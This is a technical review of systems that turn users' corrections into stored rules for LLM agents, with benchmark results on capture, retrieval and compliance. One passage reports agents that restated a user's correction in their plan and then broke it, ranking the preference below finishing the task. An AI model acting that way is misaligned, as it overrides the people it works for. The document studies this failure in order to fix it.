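An early system inferred preferences from users' edits instead of their statements. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm for it called CIPHER. A writing assistant writes a draft and the user edits it. If the edits exceed a set threshold, a model compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". CIPHER saves this description with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, merges the preferences saved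 with them and adds the result to the prompt.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated a user with a different hidden preference for each type of document. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

The preferences behind these gains were often wrong. For summaries, the preference CIPHER used was closer to the correct hidden preference than to any other in 48% to 57% of rounds, depending on the version, compared with 20% for guessing. For emails, this happened in 36% to 49% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing, and the version that needed the least editing matched least often. Some descriptions also included details that didn't belong. For film reviews, the hidden preference was for direct, concise questions and answers, but one late entry read "Concise, Structured Q&A with Whimsical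 Clarity".

A rule applied to the wrong documents can be worse than no rule. Two simpler systems that inferred a single preference for all documents required about 20% and 35% more editing on summaries than using no learning. CIPHER stores its preferences as ordinary text, so users can read them and fix mistakes.

### How TellOnce writes a rule

TellOnce derives rules from what the user says and does not store feedback whose meaning or scope is unclear. Its learner runs in the background and splits this work among several model calls.

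The first call reads only the user's latest message and flags possible corrections, including doubtful ones. If it finds one, a second call reads roughly the last 10,000 characters of the session. It records what the user rejects, what remains acceptable and what future behaviour the remark may imply, and must support this with exact quotations from the user's message. The second call can use the earlier conversation to work out what "it" refers to, but not to add a requirement the user never stated.

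Another call, the resolver, checks this interpretation against the user's words and the existing rules. It can keep, revise, replace or split a rule, add a new one, defer the decision, or reject the interpretation. If a reference is still unclear, the system retrieves up to five passages from the session and tries once more. The resolver may remove an existing requirement only if the user has explicitly retracted it.

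The analyst's remark doesn't indicate how long it applies, so the resolver might well defer it. "From now on, include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts in client reports" would give the resolver enough information to form a rule. If the analyst later wrote "leave it out this time", the rule would not change. "Leave it out of tables from now on" would add an exception to the rule.

Once TellOnce has a rule, a compiler assigns it one of four outcomes:

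- **A programmatic check.** Code tests compliance directly. This works only for rules that apply everywhere without conditions or exceptions, and it covers just three kinds of requirement: fields that a structured reply must contain, word limits, and fields that must have a particular value.
- **A model-based check.** A language model judges compliance from evidence such as a file or a draft reply.
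- **Guidance only.** The rule is clear, but the compiler could not produce a reliable check, so the agent sees the rule and nothing checks it.
- **Inactive.** The meaning is ambiguous, so the agent never sees the rule.

The rule about client reports would need a model-based check because the rule doesn't apply everywhere and a program that finds "240" without a symbol can't easily distinguish revenue from the number of employees.

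Before activating a check, the compiler writes three to nine test cases. For this rule, "revenue of $240 million" could be a case that complies, "revenue of 240 million" one that violates the rule, and "240 employees" one where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call reviews the check and labels the cases without seeing the compiler's labels. If the two sets of labels agree, the system runs the check on every case, and each result has to match its label. If a proposal fails, the compiler gets up to three rounds to revise it before the rule becomes guidance or inactive.

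This procedure tests whether the check matches the stored rule, so it can't reliably catch a rule that misstates what the user meant. If the learner had wrongly stored "show all amounts in US dollars", a check that enforced currency conversion could pass every case.

### How Forge Decision Context writes a rule

Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system, Forge Decision Context, uses the recorded trace of a session to classify each of the user's follow-up messages as a correction, an acceptance or a new request. It first looks for words such as "wrong", "actually" and "instead", then uses a language model to classify messages that the keywords don't settle. The USD remark contains none of those words, so detecting it depends on the model.

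The system then groups corrections by conversation and by person, and ends a group when that person accepts the result. Suppose the analyst first writes "add the currency", then "I meant the symbol, not the word dollars", and then accepts the report. Because the system reads these messages as a group, it produces one rule based on the final version, whereas reading them separately could produce two rules, one of them already out of date.

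Claude Sonnet 4 compiles each chain into a directive with several labels. For the USD remark and another of the paper's examples, a correction about scanning cloud storage, the main fields would look roughly like this:

| Field | USD remark | Storage correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Include the USD symbol next to monetary amounts | Use the recursive option when scanning S3 buckets |
| Type | Format | Content |
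| Trigger | Start of the task | The step before the failed scan |

The compiler chooses the trigger by looking for the point in the trace where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. The system links the rule to that point and reminds the agent of it when a later session reaches a similar point. An agent about to scan a storage bucket would therefore get the reminder before it starts.

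A search based on similarity of meaning often misses formatting rules, since a request for a report on Beta Inc. has little in common with a sentence about currency symbols. Forge Decision Context therefore loads all formatting rules at the start of each task. This makes the USD rule hard to miss, but it can also spread errors. If the compiler mistakenly turned the remark into "show all amounts in US dollars" and labelled it as formatting, the agent would receive the bad rule in every task. TellOnce's required quotations might catch such an error, but Vahdat and Vaezipoor describe no equivalent.

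The system also merges duplicate rules, replaces a person's older rules with their newer ones, and flags disagreements between people. It saves the instruction without the reason for it, because adding a one-sentence justification did not improve compliance on any model tested and sometimes slightly reduced it. Some of its rules come from failed tool calls that no user corrected.

### What Claude Code and Codex save

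Commercial coding agents have similar features, although their documentation describes a much looser process. In Claude Code, the model that does the work also selects what to save. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto memory has four types of notes: facts about the user, feedback, the state of the project, and pointers to outside information. Feedback includes corrections and approaches the user has confirmed.

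Claude saves a note if it judges that the information would be useful in a future conversation. It skips anything it can work out from the code or that the project's CLAUDE.md file already covers. It might therefore skip a correction like "use the project's logger, not print" if most of the code already calls the logger, even though it had the same code available when it used print.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes its notes after the conversation. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that waits until a conversation has been idle for some time. One model extracts memories from each conversation and another consolidates them. The process skips short sessions, so it may never process a correction typed during a quick fix.

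| | Claude Code auto memory | Codex memories |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes, in local sessions | No |
| When it saves | During the session | In the background, once a conversation is idle |
| Where notes go | A folder for each project on the user's computer | A folder in the user's Codex directory |
| What the user sees | A notice such as "Saved 2 memories", and files to browse | Files to inspect |
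| How the user controls it | Edit or delete any note, or turn the feature off | Choose whether a conversation may use or create memories |

OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits to Codex's files, since the system generates them. Claude Code's notes are meant to be edited, but each one normally stays with one project on one machine, so the analyst's preference for USD symbols would not apply in their other projects or be available to a colleague's agent.

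Claude Code also keeps the details of each note in a separate file and loads only an index at the start of a session. If the index line reads "report formatting preferences", the agent has to open the file to learn about the USD symbol.

OpenAI recommends putting rules that must always apply in the AGENTS.md file. In Claude Code, a user can ask the agent to add a correction to CLAUDE.md. If the user doesn't, the agent saves even an explicit request such as "always use pnpm, not npm" (two tools for installing software packages) to auto memory. Neither company's documentation reports how often these features miss a correction or record it wrongly.

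### How often capture goes wrong

The most direct measurements come from Zhou and colleagues, who tested parts of TellOnce separately. They worded 24 behaviours that recurred in real correction logs eight ways each, for a total of 192 instructions. They tested rule updates and checks on smaller sets.

| Step | Correct |
|---|---|
| Accepting instructions that should last | 113 of 120 |
| Rejecting instructions meant for one task | 48 of 48 |
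| Deferring instructions that don't make clear when they apply | 24 of 24 |
| Faithfully extracting the behaviour, scope and trigger of lasting instructions | 105 of 120 |
| Choosing the right update and the right existing rule to change | 13 of 16 |
| Producing a check that passes all its test cases, for rules that can be checked | 8 of 12 |

TellOnce thus lost or distorted about one in eight lasting instructions before any later task began. Results also depend on the model, as Claude Haiku 4.5 deferred only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

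These results probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers worded each instruction to have a definite right answer, unlike a bare remark about USD symbols. The test also doesn't measure how often the learner overlooks a correction in an ordinary conversation. Vahdat and Vaezipoor report only how well the whole system changes behaviour, without separate error rates for detection or extraction.

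*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests extraction from whole conversations. It had 20 models read generated conversations one session at a time and record what was worth remembering, then compared the records with human-reviewed lists. On average, 54% of the entries from open-weight models and 61% of those from proprietary models were correct. But open-weight models found only 15% of the entries on the lists and proprietary models only 18%, so both groups missed far more entries than they got wrong.

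The lists also include many facts and events, which the models captured worst. They did better on the agent's role and working methods, the entries most like standing corrections. The average F1 score, which combines the share of recorded entries that are correct with the share of listed entries that the models recorded, was about 50% for role and working methods and 16% for events. If 60% of the recorded working methods were correct, an F1 of 50% would mean that the models found about 43% of those on the lists. They may therefore miss more than half of even the explicit rules about how to work.

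Updating old entries was even less reliable. When Tao and colleagues gave the models a correct set of old memories and a correct list of new ones, 78% of the deletions by proprietary models and 84% of those by open-weight models were wrong. These error rates support TellOnce's restriction on removing rules. *HaluMem* (2025), which concerns information about users more than rules for agents, found that most dedicated memory systems made the opposite error, missing over half of the updates they should have made.

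Deciding whether to save something at all is a separate difficulty. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) wrote 70 test situations for *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* in which a model could save a piece of information, use it only for now, check it against an outside source, or ask the user. Ten involved one-off corrections, and the annotators found something worth saving in two of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right action in 81% to 84% of cases when it only had to name the action, but in 53% when it had to call the corresponding tool. It wrongly saved something in at most 6% of cases when naming the action and in 10% when calling the tool. The two set-ups also used differently worded prompts, so the need to call a tool may not fully explain these differences. In both, the models could see the later task when they decided, whereas a system that captures corrections as they arrive has to guess what later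 tasks will be.

In 12 of the situations, the right choice was to ask the user. Sonnet 4.6 did so in six to eight of them, depending on the prompt. Asking the analyst "for every report, or just this one?" would immediately settle the scope of the USD remark, but Claude Code seldom stopped to ask for clarification in the *SWE-chat* logs.

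## Why a stored correction may still not be followed

For a stored correction to take effect, the system must show it to the agent at the right moment, and the agent must then act on it. Zhou and colleagues call the difference between having a correction available and following it the "access–compliance gap".

Researchers measured the gap between storing a correction and following it, using 32 coding-agent transcripts from one developer's roughly two months of daily use. Each transcript was about a million tokens long. They extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with agent behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, with 29 checks covering areas such as cleanup, workflow and style. The task wording did not mention the preference being tested. The other 123 records supplied the stored corrections.

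Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent received | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | The task alone | 31.6% |
| Mem0 | Up to five memories found by search | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules | The hand-written rules that applied to the task | 54.0% |
| All rules | All 29 hand-written rules | 55.0% |
| Compiled rules | The relevant preferences as scoped rules, with checks on the agent's behaviour | 70.1% |

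One correction, paraphrased, was "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Mem0 stored this as a description of the user's preference. The hand-written rule was to remove temporary files before stopping. The compiled rule also specified that it applies when a task may create files and that a checker should inspect the final workspace.

Putting every rule in the agents' context raised compliance by 23.4 percentage points over giving them no rules, about a third of the possible improvement. The agents still failed 45% of checks, and a failed search can't explain those failures because the rules were already in context. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it anyway. In others, it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

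Removing the irrelevant rules made almost no difference, perhaps because 29 rules are few enough to read in full. Mem0 may have scored lower because its search missed the right memory, or because a description of the user is a weaker prompt than an instruction.

The 70.1% result reflects two changes. Compiled rules define more precisely when a preference applies and what counts as following it, and a checker compares the agent's behaviour with those criteria during the run. If the checker finds a leftover debug file and the agent then deletes it, compliance improves even though the agent ignored the rule at first. The diagnostic doesn't show how much of the 16-point gain over "relevant rules" comes from each change.

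### Knowing a preference without using it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, found a similar gap in chat assistants. They gave 16 systems conversations containing 1,000 user preferences and tested each preference twice. One question asked about it directly, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other set a task where it should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. They calculated:

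utilization rate = preferences both recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in context, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3% with the whole history in context and 54.6% when Mem0 supplied extracted facts instead. A model can therefore be more likely to act on a preference when a memory store supplies it as an extracted fact than when it is somewhere in the full history.

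The exact rates depend on a strict test. A response passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's response without memory, so a model that would have suggested an indoor picnic anyway could fail. All the dedicated memory systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

A newer benchmark, MemPABench, tests separately whether an assistant chooses the right behaviour and whether it carries it out. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users with preferences about how an assistant should work, such as how much it explains and when it acts without asking. At certain points, the assistant had to name the setting it would use before responding.

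When the researchers told the assistants the right setting, the assistants selected it at least 96% of the time for every combination of model and user. Of the responses that followed a correct choice, 95% matched it well for most settings, but only 60% did for five settings, including giving terse answers, hiding the reasoning and asking for missing information step by step. One assistant correctly chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. The hardest preferences to follow went against the models' usual habits, as many corrections do.

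### Why a search misses the rule that applies

Most memory stores search by similarity. An embedding model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and the search compares the list for the current request, q, with the list for each stored memory, r:

similarity(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

The score is high when the two texts have similar meanings, and the system gives the agent a fixed number of the highest-scoring results. This works well for a question like "Where is the payments database?", because the answer is likely to mention it too.

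A standing correction often doesn't resemble the request it applies to. The USD remark didn't resemble a request for a report on another company, and the logger rule doesn't resemble a request to add retries to the payments service.

*Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested this using Wikipedia's policy on neutral writing. A model had to rewrite sentences that broke the policy, using retrieved guidance. For a sentence calling Hamas a "militant organization", the similarity search returned advice on describing political movements. The rule that applied, on stating disputed characterizations in Wikipedia's own voice, ranked low because it shared little wording with the sentence.

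The alternative was to ask a language model, for each rule separately, whether the sentence met that rule's condition. The researchers tried both methods on raw passages of the policy and on short rules extracted from it. The table shows how often the rewrite fixed the violation:

| Guidance | Chosen by similarity | Chosen by whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw passages | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Extracted rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

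Rewriting the policy as clean rules barely helped when the system still searched for them by similarity. Changing how it selected rules helped more, but required over a hundred model judgments per sentence. Giving the model every rule reached 62.6%, nearly matching the best method. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that selection adds little when the whole list fits comfortably in the context.

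Similarity search did better with rules about Python style. With DeepSeek-V4, the best similarity search scored 9.21 out of 10 on an automatic style check, while selection by applicability scored 9.36. Sun and colleagues explain that such rules resemble the code they govern. The system might therefore find the logger rule if it searched with the agent's draft code, which contains a print call, instead of the user's request.

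*InsightEmb* (2026) instead trains the embedding model to match what the agent needs to do next. In one of its examples, an agent in a simulated house had to heat a potato but hadn't found it yet. The ordinary model retrieved a rule about heating, while the trained model retrieved one about where to look first.

### Objections that stay in the store

MemPABench shows how often the search problem arises with memory systems in current use. Each assistant worked through 99 sessions per user, covering four simulated months. The users never named the setting they wanted and only reacted to what the assistant did. Afterwards, the researchers tested whether the assistant chose the setting each user preferred:

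| Memory | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Raw messages with similarity search | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| A notes file, loaded in full | 59.2% |

The three systems that relied on search did essentially no better than random choice, which would have scored 45.2%. Two model judges examined a sample of what the assistants had in context when they decided. They found an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases with the search-based systems and in 60 of 111 with the notes file. Search mostly returned what had happened in earlier sessions, such as which tasks the assistant had done and for whom.

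In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the assistant. All the systems had stored the objection, but when a similar choice came up, the search over raw messages returned the old reminder without the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With all three, the assistant chose to contact the user often. With the notes file, which included the objection, it correctly chose to hold back. Retrieving the mistake without its correction may be worse than retrieving nothing, because the agent sees an example of the behaviour the user rejected.

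Loading every stored correction works only while the file is short. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a language model selects the applicable rules from a growing library. With 47 rules, it found 93.3% of those that applied, and 84.8% of the rules it selected were right. With 497 rules, the figures fell to 80.0% and 70.2%. An agent with hundreds of stored corrections would therefore miss about one applicable rule in five at this step, in addition to any it selected but did not follow.

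Some agents decide for themselves when to check their memory. In *PAST-Bench*, Xue, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran agents through related tasks in separate sessions, with and without access to what the agents had saved. In one group of tasks, the agent had to recall a preference or fact from an earlier session. In another, the researchers put the needed information in the agent's memory beforehand and tested whether the agent would consult it when a plausible default answer was available. With the agent framework Hermes, access to memory raised Kimi K2.6's score by 0.33 on the recall tasks and 0.05 on the consultation tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains were 0.33 and 0.06 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.23 and 0.11 for GLM-5.1. The two groups contain different tasks, and the consultation tasks left less room for improvement, so part of the difference may be unrelated to retrieval.

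*Enabling Timely Guidance before Skill Retrieval* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem with "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular kinds of task. Many agents see only a skill's short description at first, so they can't use the advice inside until they decide to open it. By then they may have committed to a poor approach. The paper's system keeps a small pool of short tips from the skills and gives the agent selected ones at every turn.

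### When the correction arrives

A rule that the agent reads at the start of a session can be far back in the context by the time it applies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends that the harness instead add reminders when the agent is about to make a decision. The agent described in the paper followed reminders more reliably when they arrived as user messages than as system instructions. Reminders on every turn lost their effect, so the developers capped how often each kind could appear.

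Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built a separate memory agent to decide when a reminder is worthwhile. It watches the working agent, keeps notes on requirements, facts and failed attempts, and before each step either adds a short reminder or adds nothing. In one customer-service task, a user claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the airline's records listed the user as a regular member. Without reminders, the working agent paid compensation based on the user's claim. When the memory agent was in use, it reminded the working agent to rely on the verified records.

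The researchers compared several versions on 278 customer-service tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the work and Claude Opus 4.6 writing the reminders:

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No added memory | 55.0% |
| All notes shown at every step | 58.6% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% |
| Reminders based only on recent steps, without notes | 60.8% |
| Reminders only when judged useful | 61.2% |
| A reminder at every step | 61.5% |

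Short reminders did slightly better than showing all the notes, but choosing when to stay silent made no clear difference overall. The version without stored notes did almost as well as the full system, so much of the gain may come from having a stronger model watch over a weaker one rather than from memory. The scores also measure whether the agent completed the task, which only sometimes depends on a rule it might have forgotten.

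### Teaching on one company and testing on another

DC-Bench tests the whole process from receiving a correction to acting on it later. Vahdat and Vaezipoor built 71 scenarios for two kinds of agent, a financial analyst and a customer-support agent. In each scenario, the agent first does a task about a company called Acme, in a session that includes corrections or tool failures it could learn from. In a new session, it then gets a question about another company, Beta. The agent has to apply the lesson to Beta, because repeating facts about Acme doesn't help.

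The tools return prearranged results, so every memory system gets the same evidence. The agent is identical in every test, and only the text the memory system adds to its context differs. GPT-4 scores the output against a list of three to eight requirements. Code checks the clear-cut requirements, such as not calling a forbidden tool, and failing one of these makes the score zero. The main results use Claude Opus 4.7 and average five runs of each scenario.

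Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested five versions of their own system, each more elaborate than the last:

| Version | What it added | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search over fragments of old session logs | 55% |
| 2 | Labels showing which actions users had corrected | 63% |
| 3 | Links between steps, people, subjects and evidence, and a further search after each tool call | 70% |
| 4 | Instructions that a model derived from the agent's own tool failures | 82% |
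| 5 | Corrections rewritten as instructions and delivered when they apply, with conflicts resolved | 95% |

Without memory, the agent scored 10%. Mem0 and Zep, which mainly store facts, scored 12% and 15%. Agent Workflow Memory and Memp, which learn procedures from past work, scored 34% and 49%.

The overall scores combine learning from users with learning from errors. Ten scenarios test whether the agent learns from failed tool calls that no user corrected, and the average on those ten rose from 0% in version 3 to 78% in version 4. That rise accounts for about 11 of the 12 points the overall average gained between the two versions. In the other 61 scenarios, the averages for the five versions are about 62%, 70%, 81%, 83% and 96%. For user corrections, the largest improvements therefore came from linking the stored records and from the changes in the final version.

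One of those final changes was to give the agent direct instructions instead of users' old remarks. In version 4, the agent reliably followed the instructions derived from tool failures but often ignored the raw corrections in the same context. Vahdat and Vaezipoor call this the "Only Rules Rule". They suggest that a correction works well in its original session partly because the wrong output is there to show what the remark is about, whereas weeks later "no, the other one" has nothing to refer to. They have not tested this hypothesis.

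The final version also changed when rules are loaded. At the start of a task, it inserts rules as an invented earlier exchange between user and assistant. After each tool call, it searches again and adds newly relevant rules to the system instructions for the next step.

This later search compares the agent's history so far with its history just before the original mistake to find each rule's trigger. Suppose a user has taught the agent to report a different revenue measure for enterprise clients, then asks for a report on Beta. The agent can't tell from the request whether Beta is an enterprise client. Once a tool returns that it is, the agent's situation resembles the one in which the user corrected it, and the search can retrieve the rule before the agent chooses a measure.

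The final version also added the fewest tokens of the five, an average of 159 per query compared with 1,705 for the first. Average compliance stayed between 93% and 97% on five other models.

However, the experiment doesn't show which of the final changes mattered most, because version 5 introduced the rewriting, the timing and the conflict resolution together. A further test, with 54 scenarios, left the original conversation in the agent's context. Compliance was 69% with the conversation alone and 90% with the final system added. But the conversation alone scored zero in the scenarios about tool failures. If all ten of those scenarios were among the 54, they would account for roughly 15 of the 21 points gained, leaving a fairly small benefit for corrections that users had actually typed.

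### TellOnce on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues' main evaluation also uses separate tasks for learning and testing, and its tasks are longer. In ClawArena, agents answer a series of questions in a workspace that changes as they work. The researchers used 8 ClawArena scenarios for learning and tested on 16 others, which contain 474 questions. They also used 30 travel-planning tasks from MemoryArena for learning and tested on 60 others, which contain 415 questions.

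During learning, a simulated user with a hidden list of preferences could correct the agent once per question. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave no more corrections. They repeated the experiment with three simulated users. The table shows the average share of test questions where the agent's answer broke at least one applicable preference, including results for PGMem, which stores what it learns about a user as a graph:

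| Benchmark | Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena | GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

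The very high rates on ClawArena don't mean that agents ignored every preference. A single violation counts against the whole answer. If five preferences applied and an agent followed each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, the rate would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

TellOnce had the lowest rate in all six comparisons, but the margins on MemoryArena were smaller. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it beat PGMem by only three points, less than the variation among the three simulated users. Even with checks and requests for revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke a preference in more than two-thirds of its ClawArena answers.

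A follow-up experiment helps with the question that the 70.1% left open. Zhou and colleagues kept the same learned rules and changed only how the agent used them. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How the agent used the rules | ClawArena violations | MemoryArena violations |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| All rules as text | 58.7% | 16.9% |
| Selected rules as text | 55.5% | 14.1% |
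| Selected rules with checks, before the final revision | 44.1% | 13.6% |
| Full system | 39.2% | 12.6% |

Showing the agent well-written rules alone produced about two-thirds of the total reduction on ClawArena and about nine-tenths on MemoryArena. Checking and revision removed another 16 points on ClawArena but less than two on MemoryArena, so how much they help depends on how often an agent ignores a rule it can see. The large gap between Mem0 and the full list of rules also suggests that what the system stores, and whether it reaches the agent, matters at least as much as enforcement.

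Following the preferences had little effect on task performance. TellOnce's task scores were within about 1.6 points of the best competing method in every comparison. On SWE-Together, a set of coding tasks where a simulated user points out problems with the solution, lessons from 60 earlier tasks raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average first-attempt score from 37.0 to 38.6. After further discussion with the user, its final score was 62.8 without the lessons and 68.2 with them. GPT-5.6 Luna's final score rose only from 57.6 to 58.2.

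In both the DC-Bench and TellOnce evaluations, researchers tested their own systems. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also wrote DC-Bench and its scoring criteria, and they adapted Agent Workflow Memory and Memp to it themselves. In their tests, Mem0 added an average of only 25 tokens per query, and they acknowledge that it might do better with different settings. In the TellOnce evaluation, GPT-6 Luna both checked the agent's work during the run and scored the final answers. If it misinterpreted a preference the same way both times, an answer revised to pass the check would also score well. TellOnce also used extra computation, and Zhou and colleagues did not give the other methods an equal amount.

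Li and colleagues, who did not build any of the memory systems they compared, also found weak results for Mem0. The high scores for TellOnce and for Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system don't yet have similar independent support, because neither paper includes a test by an outside group or with real users over time.

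## Rule files and the checks that enforce them

A rule file avoids the search problem because the harness loads it in every session, whatever the task. Suppose the developer of the payments service gets tired of repeating the remark about the logger and adds "Use the project's logger, not print" to the project's CLAUDE.md. The agent may still break the rule, and most studies of rule files haven't measured how often that happens.

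### How the file reaches the agent

Claude Code loads instructions from four places, in this order:

| Order | File | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managed policy, which an IT department installs | Everyone in the organization |
| 2 | The user's own file | One person, in every project |
| 3 | The project file | Everyone on the project, through version control |
| 4 | The local file, CLAUDE.local.md | One person, in one project |

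The order runs from the broadest scope to the narrowest, so a project instruction appears in the context after a personal one. Anthropic describes these files as context, not enforced configuration. Loading one does not delete another, whereas in ordinary software a narrower setting usually replaces a broader one. If the user's file allows print statements and the project's file prohibits them, the model receives both instructions and has to choose. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, either alone or alongside CLAUDE.md, so a team that uses several agents needs to write the logger rule only once.

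A rule in a file is more likely to survive compaction than one typed into the conversation, because the harness can read the file again. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md, any rules that aren't limited to particular files, and auto memory from disk, according to *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a blog post based on the product's documentation. The logger rule therefore comes back exactly as the developer wrote it, but auto memory notes are in the model's words.

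After compaction, a rule in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, or one limited to certain files, reloads only when the agent next works with a file that triggers it. Until then, an agent planning changes to the payments folder has only what remains in the summary. Anthropic recommends moving a rule that must survive compaction to the main file, or removing its file restriction. This is in tension with its advice to keep the main file short by moving rules for one part of the codebase into these restricted files.

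### What developers write in them

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who use AI code editors such as Cursor, and 77.78% said they change rules to correct AI errors, typically by adding a new prohibition instead of editing an existing rule. The wording may matter, since Gamage found that three of four models followed requirements better than prohibitions late in a session.

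The same study examined 1,540 rule changes in open-source projects, most commonly adding new context (29.17%) or adding detail (26.59%). These figures don't necessarily conflict with the survey, because a developer who adds "never use print in services" after a bad session has corrected an error, but the project's history may show only a new line.

Cai and colleagues also checked 160 of the changed rules to see whether the projects' files followed them. Average compliance rose from 49.14% before the change to 72.13% after it. The increase doesn't show how much the agents' behaviour changed, because developers may also have edited the files by hand, for example by removing old print statements when they added a rule about logging.

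Files that collect corrections tend to grow. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file rose by an average of 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. Of the instructions that disappeared, 67.2% were lost in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite grew by 4.8% per commit (a saved set of changes) afterward, compared with 2.8% before.

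Outside these rewrites, developers became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged. Chakrabarti's explanation is that they forget why they added it. The paper models the chance that the reason is still recoverable after *a* commits as:

P(reason recoverable) = e^(−0.222a)

The chance of deletion halves about every 3.1 commits (ln 2 / 0.222). Under this model, developers would never individually delete about three-quarters of all instructions. Once they have forgotten why an instruction was added, they would have to test whether removing it does any harm, which is much harder than leaving it in place. Because instructions can overlap, a complete test would have to cover every combination, and 39 instructions have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

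The historical evidence for this explanation is correlational, though the explanation also fits the finding that authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. In many projects, probably only one person knows the reasons for the instructions. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that, in a sample of 448 instruction files, the main author made an average of 96% of the edits to AGENTS.md files and 91% of those to CLAUDE.md files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes the edits as mostly substantive changes to instructions, so people do keep working on these files even though they seldom remove instructions from them.

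Chakrabarti's remedy is to put a comment beside each instruction recording why someone added it. In an experiment, models maintained instruction files for 51 rounds while trying to satisfy requirements they could not see. Files without comments ended up 211.3% larger than a reference set of instructions, and files with comments ended up 1.4% larger. Both satisfied 44% of the requirements. The comments were for the models maintaining the files and were not shown to the model doing the task, so the result is compatible with Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding that giving agents a reason for a rule did not improve compliance.

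The evidence is less clear on how much a long file harms compliance. In a small test on real repositories, pruning files with the help of comments improved instruction-following by 17.7%. However, McMillan found no detectable effect of file length between 25 and 500 lines. That experiment tracked only one rule, and most of the added text may not have competed with that rule the way 39 real instructions would.

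### Task success, cost and obedience

A rule file can help an agent finish the task, make it faster or cheaper, or make it follow a particular instruction, and it can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a payments service can pass every test even if it prints its errors instead of using the logger, so a study that only counts passed tests would not show whether the agent followed the logger rule.

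*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran coding agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files and tested the resulting code. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang et al., 2026) made the same comparison but measured only time and token use.

| Study | Tasks solved | Cost or time | Obedience to a given rule |
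|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | No significant change | Cost up by about 20% | Use of named tools |
| Khatri | No detectable change | Mostly unchanged | One warning, in one project |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time down 28.6%, output tokens down 16.6% | Not measured |

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 438 tasks. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and model-generated files lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. With either kind of file, agents ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost.

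Khatri's study was much smaller, with 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. The study could easily have missed a real effect, since it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-percentage-point difference. An inspection of near misses suggests why the files made so little difference. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that retried after a failure, a poor design choice that no fact about the project would have prevented.

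The efficiency results look contradictory, but the studies measured different things. Lulla and colleagues tested Codex on 124 small changes of at most 100 lines. It finished faster and wrote less, but its median total token use was almost the same because most tokens are input. Gloaguen and colleagues counted dollars and steps on a wider range of tasks. A developer can't tell from either result whether the agent will use the logger.

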